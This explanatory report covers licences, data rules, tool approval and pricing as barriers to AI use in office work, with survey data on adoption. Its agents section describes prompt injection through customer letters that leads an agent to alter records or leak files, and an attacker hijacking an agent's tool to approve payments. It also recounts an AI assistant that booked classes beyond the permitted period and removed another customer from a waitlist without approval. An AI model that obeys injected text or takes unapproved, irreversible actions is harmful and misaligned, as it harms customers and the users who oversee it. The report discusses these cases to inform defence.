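# Licences, Data Location Rules and Tool Approval as Barriers to AI in Office Work

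## What has to happen before an employee can use an AI tool at work?

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot produce text, analysis and computer code from instructions in ordinary language. They suit knowledge work, which people do mainly with documents, messages, data and software. Anyone can open a free account in a few minutes, but using it for work is more complicated because the documents usually belong to the employer and often describe customers or colleagues who have legal rights over their data.

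Four conditions have to be met before an employee can use an AI tool within the rules. Someone has to pay for a licence, unless a free version will do. The contract with the provider has to permit the intended use. The data can go only where the law allows. The employer also has to approve the tool. When a condition is not met, employees either do without or use AI without approval, which is often called shadow AI. These conditions are one possible reason why everyday use of AI lags behind what the best available models can do in tests. The main rival explanations are missing skills, limited usefulness and the way firms organise work.

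### A claims analyst's request

In a hypothetical example of how the conditions work, a claims analyst at a European insurer with 1,000 staff wants an AI assistant to summarise customers' letters about burst pipes, car accidents and injuries.

The analyst's request would be ordinary. The EU's supervisor for insurance and pensions, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI. Internal tools, such as software that extracts data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of the uses they reported. The insurers named data privacy and security, regulatory compliance and a shortage of skilled staff as their main hurdles. The first two relate directly to the analyst's request, while the skills shortage would remain even if every approval were immediate.

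The analyst first needs a seat licence, which lets one named employee use a tool for a fixed fee. Suppose the insurer has bought 200 of them for its 1,000 staff. Microsoft lets each customer's administrator decide which users get a paid Copilot licence, and an analyst without one has only the version included in the company's Microsoft subscription. How employers ration seats depends largely on price.

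The analyst might offer to pay for a personal subscription. That would meet the first condition but not settle the others. *Approval & Support*, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, still limits staff with a paid personal ChatGPT plan to using it with data that its source has already made public. To lift the limit, the university would have to complete a risk and privacy review of that version of the tool and sign a contract with the vendor. (Universities often publish their internal rules on AI tools, which companies seldom do.)

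Approval can depend more on the contract than on the model. The University of Oregon lets staff use Anthropic's Claude models on sensitive data through the premium version of Microsoft Copilot, but restricts the standalone Claude application to low-risk data. The university says this is because it has no data protection agreement covering the standalone application.

Where data is processed can block a request even if the insurer has a licence and a contract. Customer letters contain personal data, and EU law sets conditions on sending such data abroad. Microsoft offers European customers an "EU Data Boundary", a commitment about keeping their data within the region. When Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot, it placed them outside that boundary and left them off by default for customers in the EU and the UK. It has since turned on a separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint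 by default for European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, although the processing still happens outside the boundary. Two insurers with the same licences may therefore start with different models, depending on when they became customers. Processing outside the boundary is not in itself unlawful, but the insurer has to decide whether it can justify it.

The last condition is tool approval, which means passing checks by security, legal, privacy, purchasing and other staff. A tool rated favourably for one kind of data may still have other checks to pass. The University of Central Florida publishes a table of AI products and the data each may handle, and warns that a listing alone does not authorise anyone to buy or use a product. One listed product has a review pending, and another has conditional status.

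Approval also tends to come with limits. University of Waterloo's *AI tools and guidance* sorts tools by account and by the sensitivity of the data:

| Tool and account | Data made public by its source | Confidential or restricted data | Highly restricted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, university login | Yes | Yes | Only with explicit approval of the specific use |
| Claude, university login | Yes | Yes | Only with explicit approval of the specific use |
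| ChatGPT or Claude, personal account | Yes | No | No |

If the insurer adopted similar rules, the analyst could use a personal account to summarise a published guide to flood claims, but would need the company account to summarise a routine letter about a flooded kitchen. If the letter had a medical report attached, the analyst might need separate permission, even though the software and the task are the same.

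The insurer can also approve a tool without its connectors, the links that let an AI tool read or change data in another program. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes controls that let administrators set each group's permissions for connected apps and web search. With the mailbox connector off, the analyst can still paste in letters one at a time, which may be good enough for ten letters a day but hardly for several hundred.

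According to Southern Methodist University in Texas's *Using AI Tools with University Data*, approval covers one edition, account and configuration of a product, and the university may revise its guidance as products and agreements change.

### Consumer accounts and business accounts

An individual opens a consumer account, free or paid, under the provider's public terms, while a business account is governed by a contract between the provider and the employer. The two may look much the same on screen, but Anthropic applies one set of terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans and another to its Team and Enterprise plans.

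The best-known difference between individual and business accounts is whether the provider uses their data to train its models. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on content from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on content from business products. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic announced a similar split in 2025. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, individual users choose whether to allow training. Anthropic keeps their new conversations for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. The change did not affect accounts under its commercial terms.

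Individuals can refuse to have their data used for training at both companies, so the employer's need for control is a stronger reason than training to insist on business accounts. If the analyst uses a personal account with training off, the insurer has no contract with the provider covering the letters and cannot remove the account when the analyst leaves. OpenAI offers business customers a data processing addendum, an agreement on how the provider handles personal data for the customer. Depending on the plan, they can also get company sign-on, automatic removal of departed users, and control over how long OpenAI keeps their data.

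A business account does not guarantee that data stays where an employer requires, however. OpenAI lets eligible customers store content in any of ten countries or regions, including Europe. The eligible products include ChatGPT Enterprise but not the smaller ChatGPT Business plan. Customers who also want the model to run in their region have to opt in separately, and can do so only in the United States or Europe. An insurer that bought the wrong plan, or left the option off, could have a sound contract and still break its own rule on where data goes.

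### Chatbots, built-in assistants and agents

AI tools also differ in how much they can access. With a plain chatbot, the employee chooses what text to enter and decides what to do with the answer. A reviewer can concentrate on where the text goes, who keeps it and whether staff will check the result.

An assistant built into office software can find material for itself. Without the paid licence, Microsoft's Copilot Chat bases its answers on public web data, though Microsoft now lists a limited ability to reason over work data in this version too. With the licence, it also uses the organisation's emails, meetings and files. The assistant draws only on material that the employee already has permission to open, so old permissions become more important for the insurer. If someone once left a folder of medical reports open to the whole company, the analyst may never have come across it, but the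 assistant could find it in a search.

An agent also acts in other programs. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describe an agent in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) as a system built around an AI model, with tools, outside data, memory and a means of planning. It pursues a goal without continuous human intervention. In the analyst's case, an agent might read a letter, open the customer's claim, change its status and send a reply.

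This gives the reviewer more to ask about, starting with the agent's privileges, or permissions in other systems. The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step.

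Attackers can also hide instructions in text that a model reads, such as customer letters, which come from outside the company. This is called prompt injection. If a malicious letter spoiled a chatbot's summary, an attentive analyst might notice. But the same letter could lead an agent with access to the claims system to alter a record or send out another customer's file before anyone looked.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts how an AI assistant, asked to reserve gym classes in Australia, booked them beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The harm was small, and one incident can't establish how often agents do this, but it shows why a reviewer would want to know which actions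 a person must confirm and which can be undone.

The employer also has to consider data protection law. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly, and that agents may process more personal information than a task needs. For example, "Deal with my claims post" is a much wider purpose than "Summarise this letter", and the insurer would have to say which records it justifies opening. The ICO also expects it to be difficult to work out which company in the supply chain bears which legal responsibility.

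The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is guidance, not law, but a reviewer who followed it would probably approve the summaries and refuse the agent. The University of Waterloo also tells staff never to connect their work accounts to personal AI agents, reasoning that this gives the agent access to everything in the account, not just the item at hand.

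### Adoption, intensity and diffusion

Whether such decisions hold AI back depends partly on whether one measures adoption, intensity or diffusion. Adoption means that a worker or firm uses AI at all. Intensity is how often, or for what share of working time, adopters use it. Diffusion is the spread of AI across workers, firms and tasks over time.

The economists Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that traditional measures code a company as an adopter whether one worker uses a technology or all of them do. They illustrate the alternative with payment cards. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who have a card, multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. The same arithmetic works for AI:

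*uses per employee = share of employees who use AI × average uses per user*

If 200 of the insurer's 1,000 staff each use the assistant 20 times a week, average weekly use is 0.2 × 20, or 4 uses per employee. Suppose the insurer then forbids customer data in the tool, and each user drops to 5 uses a week. Average use falls to 1 per employee, but worker adoption stays at 20% and the insurer still counts as one adopting firm, so a survey that measured only adoption would not detect the change.

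Data from EIOPA and OpenAI show the gap between the two measures. EIOPA found most insurers still at the proof-of-concept stage, so its figure of nearly two-thirds measures firm adoption and is a poor guide to how many claims analysts have a working tool. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its centrally managed product for organisations. The amount of text the product generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose roughly fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, and their increase accounted for about half of the total growth. Among US public companies, larger firms were more likely to adopt the product but used it less per employee.

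These records cover only one provider's paying customers and leave out personal accounts, and the provider's own staff and paid contractors wrote the study. Growth inside an organisation could reflect more employees receiving access, each employee using the tool more, or both. Even so, a count of adopting firms would have missed about half of the growth.

A barrier can affect any of these quantities. A shortage of licences limits the share of employees with access. A ban on customer data or a disabled connector reduces the number of tasks employees can use AI for, which lowers intensity. Other barriers change which model people use. At the University of Waterloo, the standard Claude licence does not include the Claude Fable model, which comes only with a more expensive licence that also allows about five times as much use. An employee on the standard licence may use AI every day but with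 a model much less capable than the best ones, a gap that adoption and intensity do not measure.

Barriers also differ in what they do over time. Economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In the form that Comin and Mestieri give, the share of adopters at time *t* is

*L(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))*

Here δ₁ is the long-run level, δ₃ is the speed of adoption, and δ₂ sets the curve's position in time. If every firm's approval process took *d* months longer and nothing else changed, *t* would become *t − d*, so the curve would shift to the right by *d* months and end at the same level. A permanent cap on licences, or a lasting ban on AI for some workers, would lower δ₁. In the early years a delay can look like a cap or a ban, because each reduces the number of people using AI, but only the delay's effect fades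 without a change in policy.

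## How far does everyday use of AI trail what AI can do?

In spring 2026, about 45% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, though few of them used it every day. By autumn, about a quarter of US firms used AI. What the best available models could do in tests grew much faster than use. On a set of paid freelance projects, the best AI agent matched a professional's work 2.5% of the time in October 2025 and 41.3% of the time in November 2026. Use clearly trails capability, but it is hard to say by how much, because published rates of use range from 18% to almost 90% and are not measured in the same units as test scores.

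### Why measures of use disagree

The main official US figures on business use of AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys each panel every 12 weeks. The AI question covers only the previous two weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added a longer set of questions, the AI supplement. Using these data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

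The 18% counts each firm once. The 32% weights each firm by its number of employees, so it is the share of employees whose firm uses AI somewhere, not the share who use it themselves. Suppose the hypothetical insurer, with 1,000 staff and 200 AI licences, is in a town with nine repair shops that employ ten people each and don't use AI. The town's adoption rate could correctly be reported as 10% (the one firm in ten that uses AI), 92% (the 1,000 of 1,090 workers employed by that firm) or 18% (the 200 workers with a licence).

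US employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up less than 1% and employ 56%, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). This Federal Reserve note compares Census survey data with the Real-Time Population Survey of workers and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, whose respondents are executives.

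| Survey | What the figure is a share of | Period | Rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Firms, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers (generative AI only) | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment (large language models only) | Nov 2025 | 54% |
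| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment (any AI) | Nov 2025 | 78% |

Allen thinks the survey results differ mainly because the surveys sample different respondents and count different units. But weighting can explain only part of the gap, since it raises the Census figure by 14 points, about a quarter of the 60-point difference between 18% and 78%.

The survey questions also differ. The executives could report any of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a warehouse with robots but no chatbot would count as using AI. Census respondents may still think the Bureau's question refers to substantial use, because the Bureau first designed it that way. About one in ten answer that they do not know. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may now feel some pressure to say their firm uses AI.

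Around 10% of the businesses that received the AI supplement answered it, which still gave Bonney and colleagues about 117,000 responses. A sample of that size makes random error small, but the results could still be biased if firms that use AI are more or less willing than others to fill in a government survey. The executive survey had 1,032 responses.

The Census data also include a figure of 41%, which is easy to confuse with the one in the table. It is the share of workers employed by firms that told the Bureau their staff use AI in work tasks, so it includes every employee of such a firm, even if only one uses AI. If 41% of workers use AI themselves, the share who work alongside at least one user should be a good deal higher. The two surveys don't cover quite the same workforce, since the Census survey is limited to non-farm businesses with employees. Even so, it looks as if either firms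 overlook some of their employees' use or workers overstate it. Firms may not know about unapproved use, though Allen doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys.

A change in wording makes the Census Bureau's figures on AI use hard to compare over time. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. Until then, the Bureau had asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a manufacturer whose office staff drafted emails with ChatGPT could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI used in "any of its business functions", and the national rate jumped to about 17%. This jump is not evidence that more firms took up AI that month. Reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where more of the office work had presumably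 fallen outside the old question.

The wording changed again in October 2026. Citing an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). It also gives new examples, including generative tools for marketing and coding. The running table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that 24.6% of firms used AI in the last wave under the old wording. The share was 24.2% and then 25.0% in the first two waves under the new wording, the second of which covers the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The new name does not seem to have affected the results much, though two waves are limited evidence. Under the old wording, used from November 2025 to early October 2026, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%.

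*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains what two other figures often quoted in the press measure. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and found that nearly nine in ten worked for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function. Ramp, a US payments company, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its transaction data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Payment data does not rely on people remembering or answering truthfully, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms, and a payment does not show how many employees use the product.

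The Census survey is the best source for the share of US firms that use AI, and the Real-Time Population Survey is the best source for the share of workers who do. The high figures from executives mostly show that few people now work for a large organisation that uses no AI.

### Which firms use AI, and for what

Large firms are the most likely to use AI. Willison averaged six Census waves up to 4 October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Rates for all the smaller groups were between 21% and 24%. The rate for the largest firms had been around 30% in February.

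Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, although they tend to have the most elaborate approval procedures, which might be expected to hold adoption back. But a company with 5,000 staff counts as an adopter even if only one team uses AI, and Chatterji and colleagues found that larger companies used ChatGPT Enterprise less per employee.

Differences between sectors are wider. Allen calculated from the Census data that 37% of firms in the information sector used AI at the end of 2025, along with 33% in professional services and 30% in finance, compared with 13% in wholesale trade and 8% in accommodation and food services. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in the top three sectors. Rates for workers are higher still. In the second quarter of 2026, 69.5% of people working in professional services used generative AI in their jobs, according to Bick,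 Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

Banks and insurers hold sensitive customer data and answer to supervisors, but they have adopted AI more often than most businesses. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, summarised by TechInformed, compared the AI use firms expected in late 2025 with what they reported in the second quarter of 2026. Use in finance had grown faster than the firms predicted. Data rules evidently do not stop financial firms from adopting AI, though they may still limit what staff can do with it.

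Most firms that adopt AI use it for only a few things. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers use generative AI mostly for ordinary office tasks, such as writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). About 65% of firms confined AI to three or fewer tasks. Firm size partly explains this narrow use, since a business with four employees may not have many more than three functions.

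Size cannot explain the same pattern among workers. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which they regularly did with AI. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only about one in six. The highest rate for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Within most office occupations, then, some people use AI for a task while others with much the same job do not.

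Bick and colleagues also compared actual use with "exposure scores", which are predictions of where AI could affect work most. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than the scores predict. The researchers suggest that modest technical skills and compliance or data privacy barriers may explain the gap. Occupations in which use exceeds the prediction tend to give workers a lot of autonomy. This pattern is consistent with employers' rules holding back use, but the study did not measure those rules.

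People still spend only a small part of the working week using AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of US workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted 6.3% of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. In the third quarter of 2024, the share of workers was 28.2%, and the share of hours was 4.1% at roughly the same time. The share of workers using AI therefore grew by about 39% and the share of hours by about 54%, so most of the growth in hours came from new users. Bick and colleagues, using the same survey, found that average weekly hours per user at work were flat.

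### The pace of capability

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent did so on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An employee whose licence only covers models up to Opus 5.5 therefore has a model that succeeds on these projects about half as often as Fable 5.2.

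The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In a more extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Cheaper computation does not automatically reduce an employer's bill, however, because the provider sets the price of a seat.

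Subtracting a rate of use from a benchmark score doesn't measure the gap between what AI can do and how much it is used, because the score is a share of freelance projects and the rate is a share of firms. The subtraction gives about 16 points for November 2026 (41.3 − 25.0) but about −15 points for autumn 2025 (2.5 − 17.3), which would mean that firms were using AI well beyond its abilities. People can find a model useful for drafting a letter even if it fails nearly every freelance project, and a model that passes most of the projects may be no use to someone who can't give it the files.

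A simple model from Bick and colleagues shows how the two are related. Worker *i* uses AI for task *t* if the gain in productivity, *g*, is at least as large as that worker's cost of adopting it, *χ*. The adoption rate for the task is the share of workers for whom this holds:

*a_t = Pr(g_t ≥ χ_i,t)*, where *χ_i,t = μ_t + ξ_i + ε_i,t*

Here μ is a barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a rule against entering confidential data. ξ is specific to the worker, such as a lack of skill or interest, and ε is specific to that worker doing that task. Better models raise the gain *g*, but how much use then rises depends on how many workers face barriers just above the old gain.

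Suppose AI would save each of 100 claims analysts 30 minutes a day. Forty would use it for that saving, another 10 would use it only if it saved at least an hour, and the other 50 work in teams that forbid it. Adoption is 40%. If a new model doubles the saving to an hour, adoption rises to 50%, and no later model will raise it further until the rule changes. Adoption would be the same if those 50 analysts were allowed to use AI but didn't know how, so adoption rates alone don't show whether people lack permission or skill.

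### Three lags

Time is a better unit for the comparison, since one can date both the release of a model and what happens to it at work. For a given model and worker, there are three lags to measure:

- The **access lag** runs from the model's release until the worker may use it at work. It includes the employer's approval process and any wait for a licence or for the model to become available in the right region.
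- The **uptake lag** runs from access to regular use, for example at least once a week.
- The **work-change lag** runs from regular use to a lasting change in the work, such as a redesigned process or a different division of labour.

Suppose a model comes out in January, the claims analyst gets access four months later, in May, and uses it weekly by July, and the insurer reorganises claims handling around it the following March. The whole process takes 14 months. With immediate access, it would have taken 10, if the other lags stayed the same. The access lag can also differ between models in the same product. It may be close to zero when the provider adds a model to a tool the employer has already approved, and much longer when the new model is switched off by default, as Anthropic's models in Copilot were for European customers.

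Surveys show that regular use of AI at work is much less common than use of any kind. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had done so in the past week and 12% had used it daily that week. Gallup's poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), found that 50% used AI at work, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily. These figures are shares of workers at one moment, so to measure the lag itself, researchers would have to follow the same people from the day they received access.

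Some evidence also suggests that work has changed little so far. Kemp's Gallup analysis, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. In organisations that have introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had improved their productivity. Executives report less of an effect. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no impact on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Both groups may be right. Workers in the Real-Time Population Survey estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. An employee could easily notice a saving of that size, but it might not show in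 a company's accounts.

Licences, contracts, data rules and approval have their most direct effect on the access lag, but none of these surveys measures it. Allen treats the executives' 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI tools at work, but that figure doesn't show how long access was delayed.

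## How do licence prices decide who gets access?

A seat for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version of Microsoft's AI assistant, costs $30 a month, so the hypothetical insurer would pay $360,000 a year to give all 1,000 staff one. If an hour of an employee's time costs $60, a seat pays for itself if it saves half an hour a month. Microsoft has sold only about one Copilot seat for every 16 of its Microsoft 365 subscriptions for organisations, although by this calculation almost any employer should buy seats for everyone who works at a computer. This is partly because of how providers set their prices and partly because employers find it hard to tell what a seat saves them.

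### Seats, bundles and minimum purchases

Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* lists the $30 price for customers who pay yearly. Microsoft's main competitors charge between $20 and $60 for an ordinary seat, but their plans differ in who may buy them and how much use the fee covers.

| Plan | Price per user per month | Size limits | What the fee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 | None | Everyday use, with limits on some models |
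| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business | $18–$32, depending on the plan | Up to 300 seats | Everyday use, with limits on some models |
| ChatGPT Business | $20 (Standard) or $100 (Premium) | Up to 200 seats | Use up to a limit for each seat |
| Claude Team | $20 (Standard) or $100 (Premium) | 2 to 150 seats | Use up to a limit for each seat |
| Claude Enterprise | $20 | At least 20 seats | Access only |
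| Gemini Enterprise Business | $25 | Up to 500 users | Use up to a quota |
| Gemini Enterprise Standard or Plus | $35 or $60 | None | Use up to a quota |

The Claude Enterprise price comes from Morph, a software vendor. The Gemini prices come from a list that Google Cloud (2026) gave UK public-sector buyers in January. The OpenAI and Anthropic prices assume yearly billing. Monthly billing costs 25% more for ChatGPT Business and Claude Team.

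The insurer could use ChatGPT Business or Claude Team for one department, but both plans limit the number of seats, so it would need an Enterprise contract to cover all its staff. Since August 2026, OpenAI has allowed no more than 200 paid seats on a new ChatGPT Business subscription, and Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* gives a maximum of 150 for Claude Team. An Anthropic Enterprise seat costs the same $20 as a Standard Team seat, but the customer also pays for all use. A firm of 150 people can therefore buy Claude for all its staff at a flat price, which a firm of 1,000 can't do.

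Minimum purchases put small buyers at a disadvantage. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft sold Copilot only in orders of at least 300 seats until January 2024, which cost at least $108,000 a year at list price. Customers can now buy a single seat. Google sells a cheaper Gemini seat for frontline workers, at $7 to $15 a month, but Google Cloud requires the customer to have at least 150 users on the Standard or Plus edition first. Those 150 seats cost at least $63,000 a year.

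Bundles take away the decision about who gets a seat. Microsoft's E7 suite combines Copilot with office software, security products and tools for managing agents, at $99 per user per month according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. An employer that buys E7 for its staff has bought Copilot for all of them, including those who never asked for it. Google has gone further and built AI features into its ordinary Workspace plans for businesses, which cost $7, $14 or $22 a month on annual terms. (Bundling can also shorten an employer's review of a tool.)

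Until recently, customers needed a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription to buy Copilot. Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026) reports that Microsoft has dropped this requirement for new licences and is offering up to 15% off for up to 300 seats until the end of December. The insurer already has Microsoft 365, so it gains nothing from the change, but a company that uses Google's email and documents no longer has to pay for a second office suite to get Copilot.

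Many customers pay less than the list price. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways*, reported that discounts of 20% to 40% on Copilot had become normal, which would cut the insurer's bill for all its staff to between $216,000 and $288,000. Foley is editor in chief at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. SAMexpert, however, has found lasting discounts hard to negotiate. Neither publishes the contracts behind its view, and both could be right if the largest buyers get terms that others don't. Google's price list for UK public buyers includes no volume discount, even for those who spend more than £5 million a year.

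### How many seats has Microsoft sold?

Microsoft first published a count of Copilot seats in January 2026, when it had sold 15 million. *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats*, from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, calculated that this was 3.3% of the 450 million paid commercial seats for Microsoft 365. The count reached 20 million in April and passed 30 million in July, according to Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*. Microsoft gave no new figure in October, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), published by the trade publication CRN. By then Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats, according to Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. Dividing the July count by the October total gives 6.4%, which is probably a little low because Microsoft kept selling Copilot in between.

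Some employers have stopped rationing seats. Law reports that NHS England is extending Copilot to 505,000 staff and that HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats. The number of enterprise customers that give Copilot to most of their workforce grew by nearly 75% in the quarter to June. Microsoft did not say how many such customers there are, so the total number of seats could come from a few large organisations that cover everyone, many organisations that each cover a few people, or a mix of both.

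The number of paid Copilot seats doesn't measure how many people use AI at work. It leaves out people without a seat, including subscribers who use the free Copilot Chat, as Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. It also includes people who have a seat but don't use it. Microsoft said that daily users rose by nearly 50% in the quarter to September 2026 and more than fivefold in a year, but didn't disclose how many there were. Microsoft also said that its audit system had recorded 24 billion Copilot interactions in the last quarter of 2025. *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) notes that many such records are automatic, as when Word summarises a document.

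Estimates of how many licences go unused conflict. According to Microsoft, weekly engagement with Copilot now matches that of Outlook and Teams, and customers that reach 80% monthly active use do so within days of buying, when it used to take months. The second claim covers only customers that reached 80%, and opening the assistant once a month is normally enough to count as active. In Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (2026), Chris Miller of ATB Technologies, a Microsoft reseller, suggests that 80% of a customer's users could be wasting their licence. This is his impression, given without data while arguing for billing by use.

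### Why firms ration a seat that seems to pay for itself

The half-hour threshold assumes that the employee turns every saved minute into useful work. Without that assumption, it becomes:

*hours to save per month = monthly price ÷ (hourly labour cost × share of saved time that becomes useful work)*

If the claims analyst saves an hour but spends only 12 minutes of it on other claims, the share is 0.2 and the threshold rises from half an hour to two and a half hours a month. US workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of their working hours, or about three and a half hours in a 160-hour month, which is still above the threshold. But workers who like a tool may overestimate how much time it saves them.

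Saved time also doesn't cover the cost of a licence by itself. The insurer pays for the seat out of a software budget and gets back a few minutes at a time, spread over many people's days. To recover the money, it has to settle more claims with the same staff, pay less overtime or leave a vacancy unfilled. A manager who can't point to any of these will have trouble defending $360,000, even if every analyst is glad of the help.

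The next user may also gain much less than the first. Suppose the insurer's staff fall into three groups:

| Staff | Time saved per month | Value at $60 an hour | Value if a third becomes useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 keen users with a lot of paperwork | 3 hours | $180 | $60 |
| 300 moderate users | 1 hour | $60 | $20 |
| 500 occasional users | 10 minutes | $10 | $3.33 |

If all the saved time becomes useful work, the average seat returns $59 a month, nearly twice its price. But each of the last 500 seats loses $20 a month, or $120,000 a year in total. The insurer would do best to buy 500 seats, or 200 if only a third of the saved time becomes useful work. An employer may therefore be right to refuse licences to most of its staff even if Copilot pays for itself on average.

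In practice, the insurer would not know in advance who belongs to which group, and yearly contracts make buying too many seats a more expensive mistake than buying too few. Anthropic lets a customer on its self-serve Enterprise plan add seats at any time but not remove them before the year is up. Under such terms, if the insurer buys 200 seats and finds that 300 more people would benefit, it can add the extra seats within the month. If it buys 1,000 at Copilot's price and half go unused, it will have wasted $180,000 by the time it can renew for fewer. Starting small is the cautious choice, but some people who would have benefited from the start will have to wait.

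Annual budgets can lengthen the access lag. In September, the reseller Net Friends was already discussing 2027 budgets with its clients, according to Millward's *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (2026). An employee who asks for a licence just after the budget closes could wait most of a year for the money, even if the security team approves the tool quickly. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens.

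Evidence on how firms choose who gets a licence is thin and comes mostly from people who sell or advise on licences. ATB advises clients to give Copilot to selected users first. In *We Bought Copilot. What Are We Paying For Now?* (The Licensing Guide, 2026), the consultant Jukka Niiranen describes asking business leaders at a conference in Oslo whether they assign licences by the organisation chart or by the work that would benefit most. He doubts that many organisations have a good answer. If seniority decides, the insurer's directors may have licences they seldom use while the analysts who handle the letters have none.

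### Paying for use

Providers increasingly charge for use of a tool as well as access to it. Microsoft charges for use in credits, at one cent each. The per-user Copilot licence covers what the company calls everyday tasks, such as summarising a document or turning a meeting transcript into bullet points. Longer jobs that an employee hands to an agent, for example in Copilot Cowork, use credits. The number of credits depends on the model, the running time, the material the agent reads and the actions it takes.

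A light task, such as a weekly status update, uses up to 300 credits, or $3. A medium task can use up to 700, or $7. Microsoft's example is an agent using emails, files and the calendar to prepare a briefing document, a spreadsheet and a presentation for a meeting. Ten medium tasks a month at that maximum would cost $70, more than twice the $30 price of the seat, and bring the employee's total to $100.

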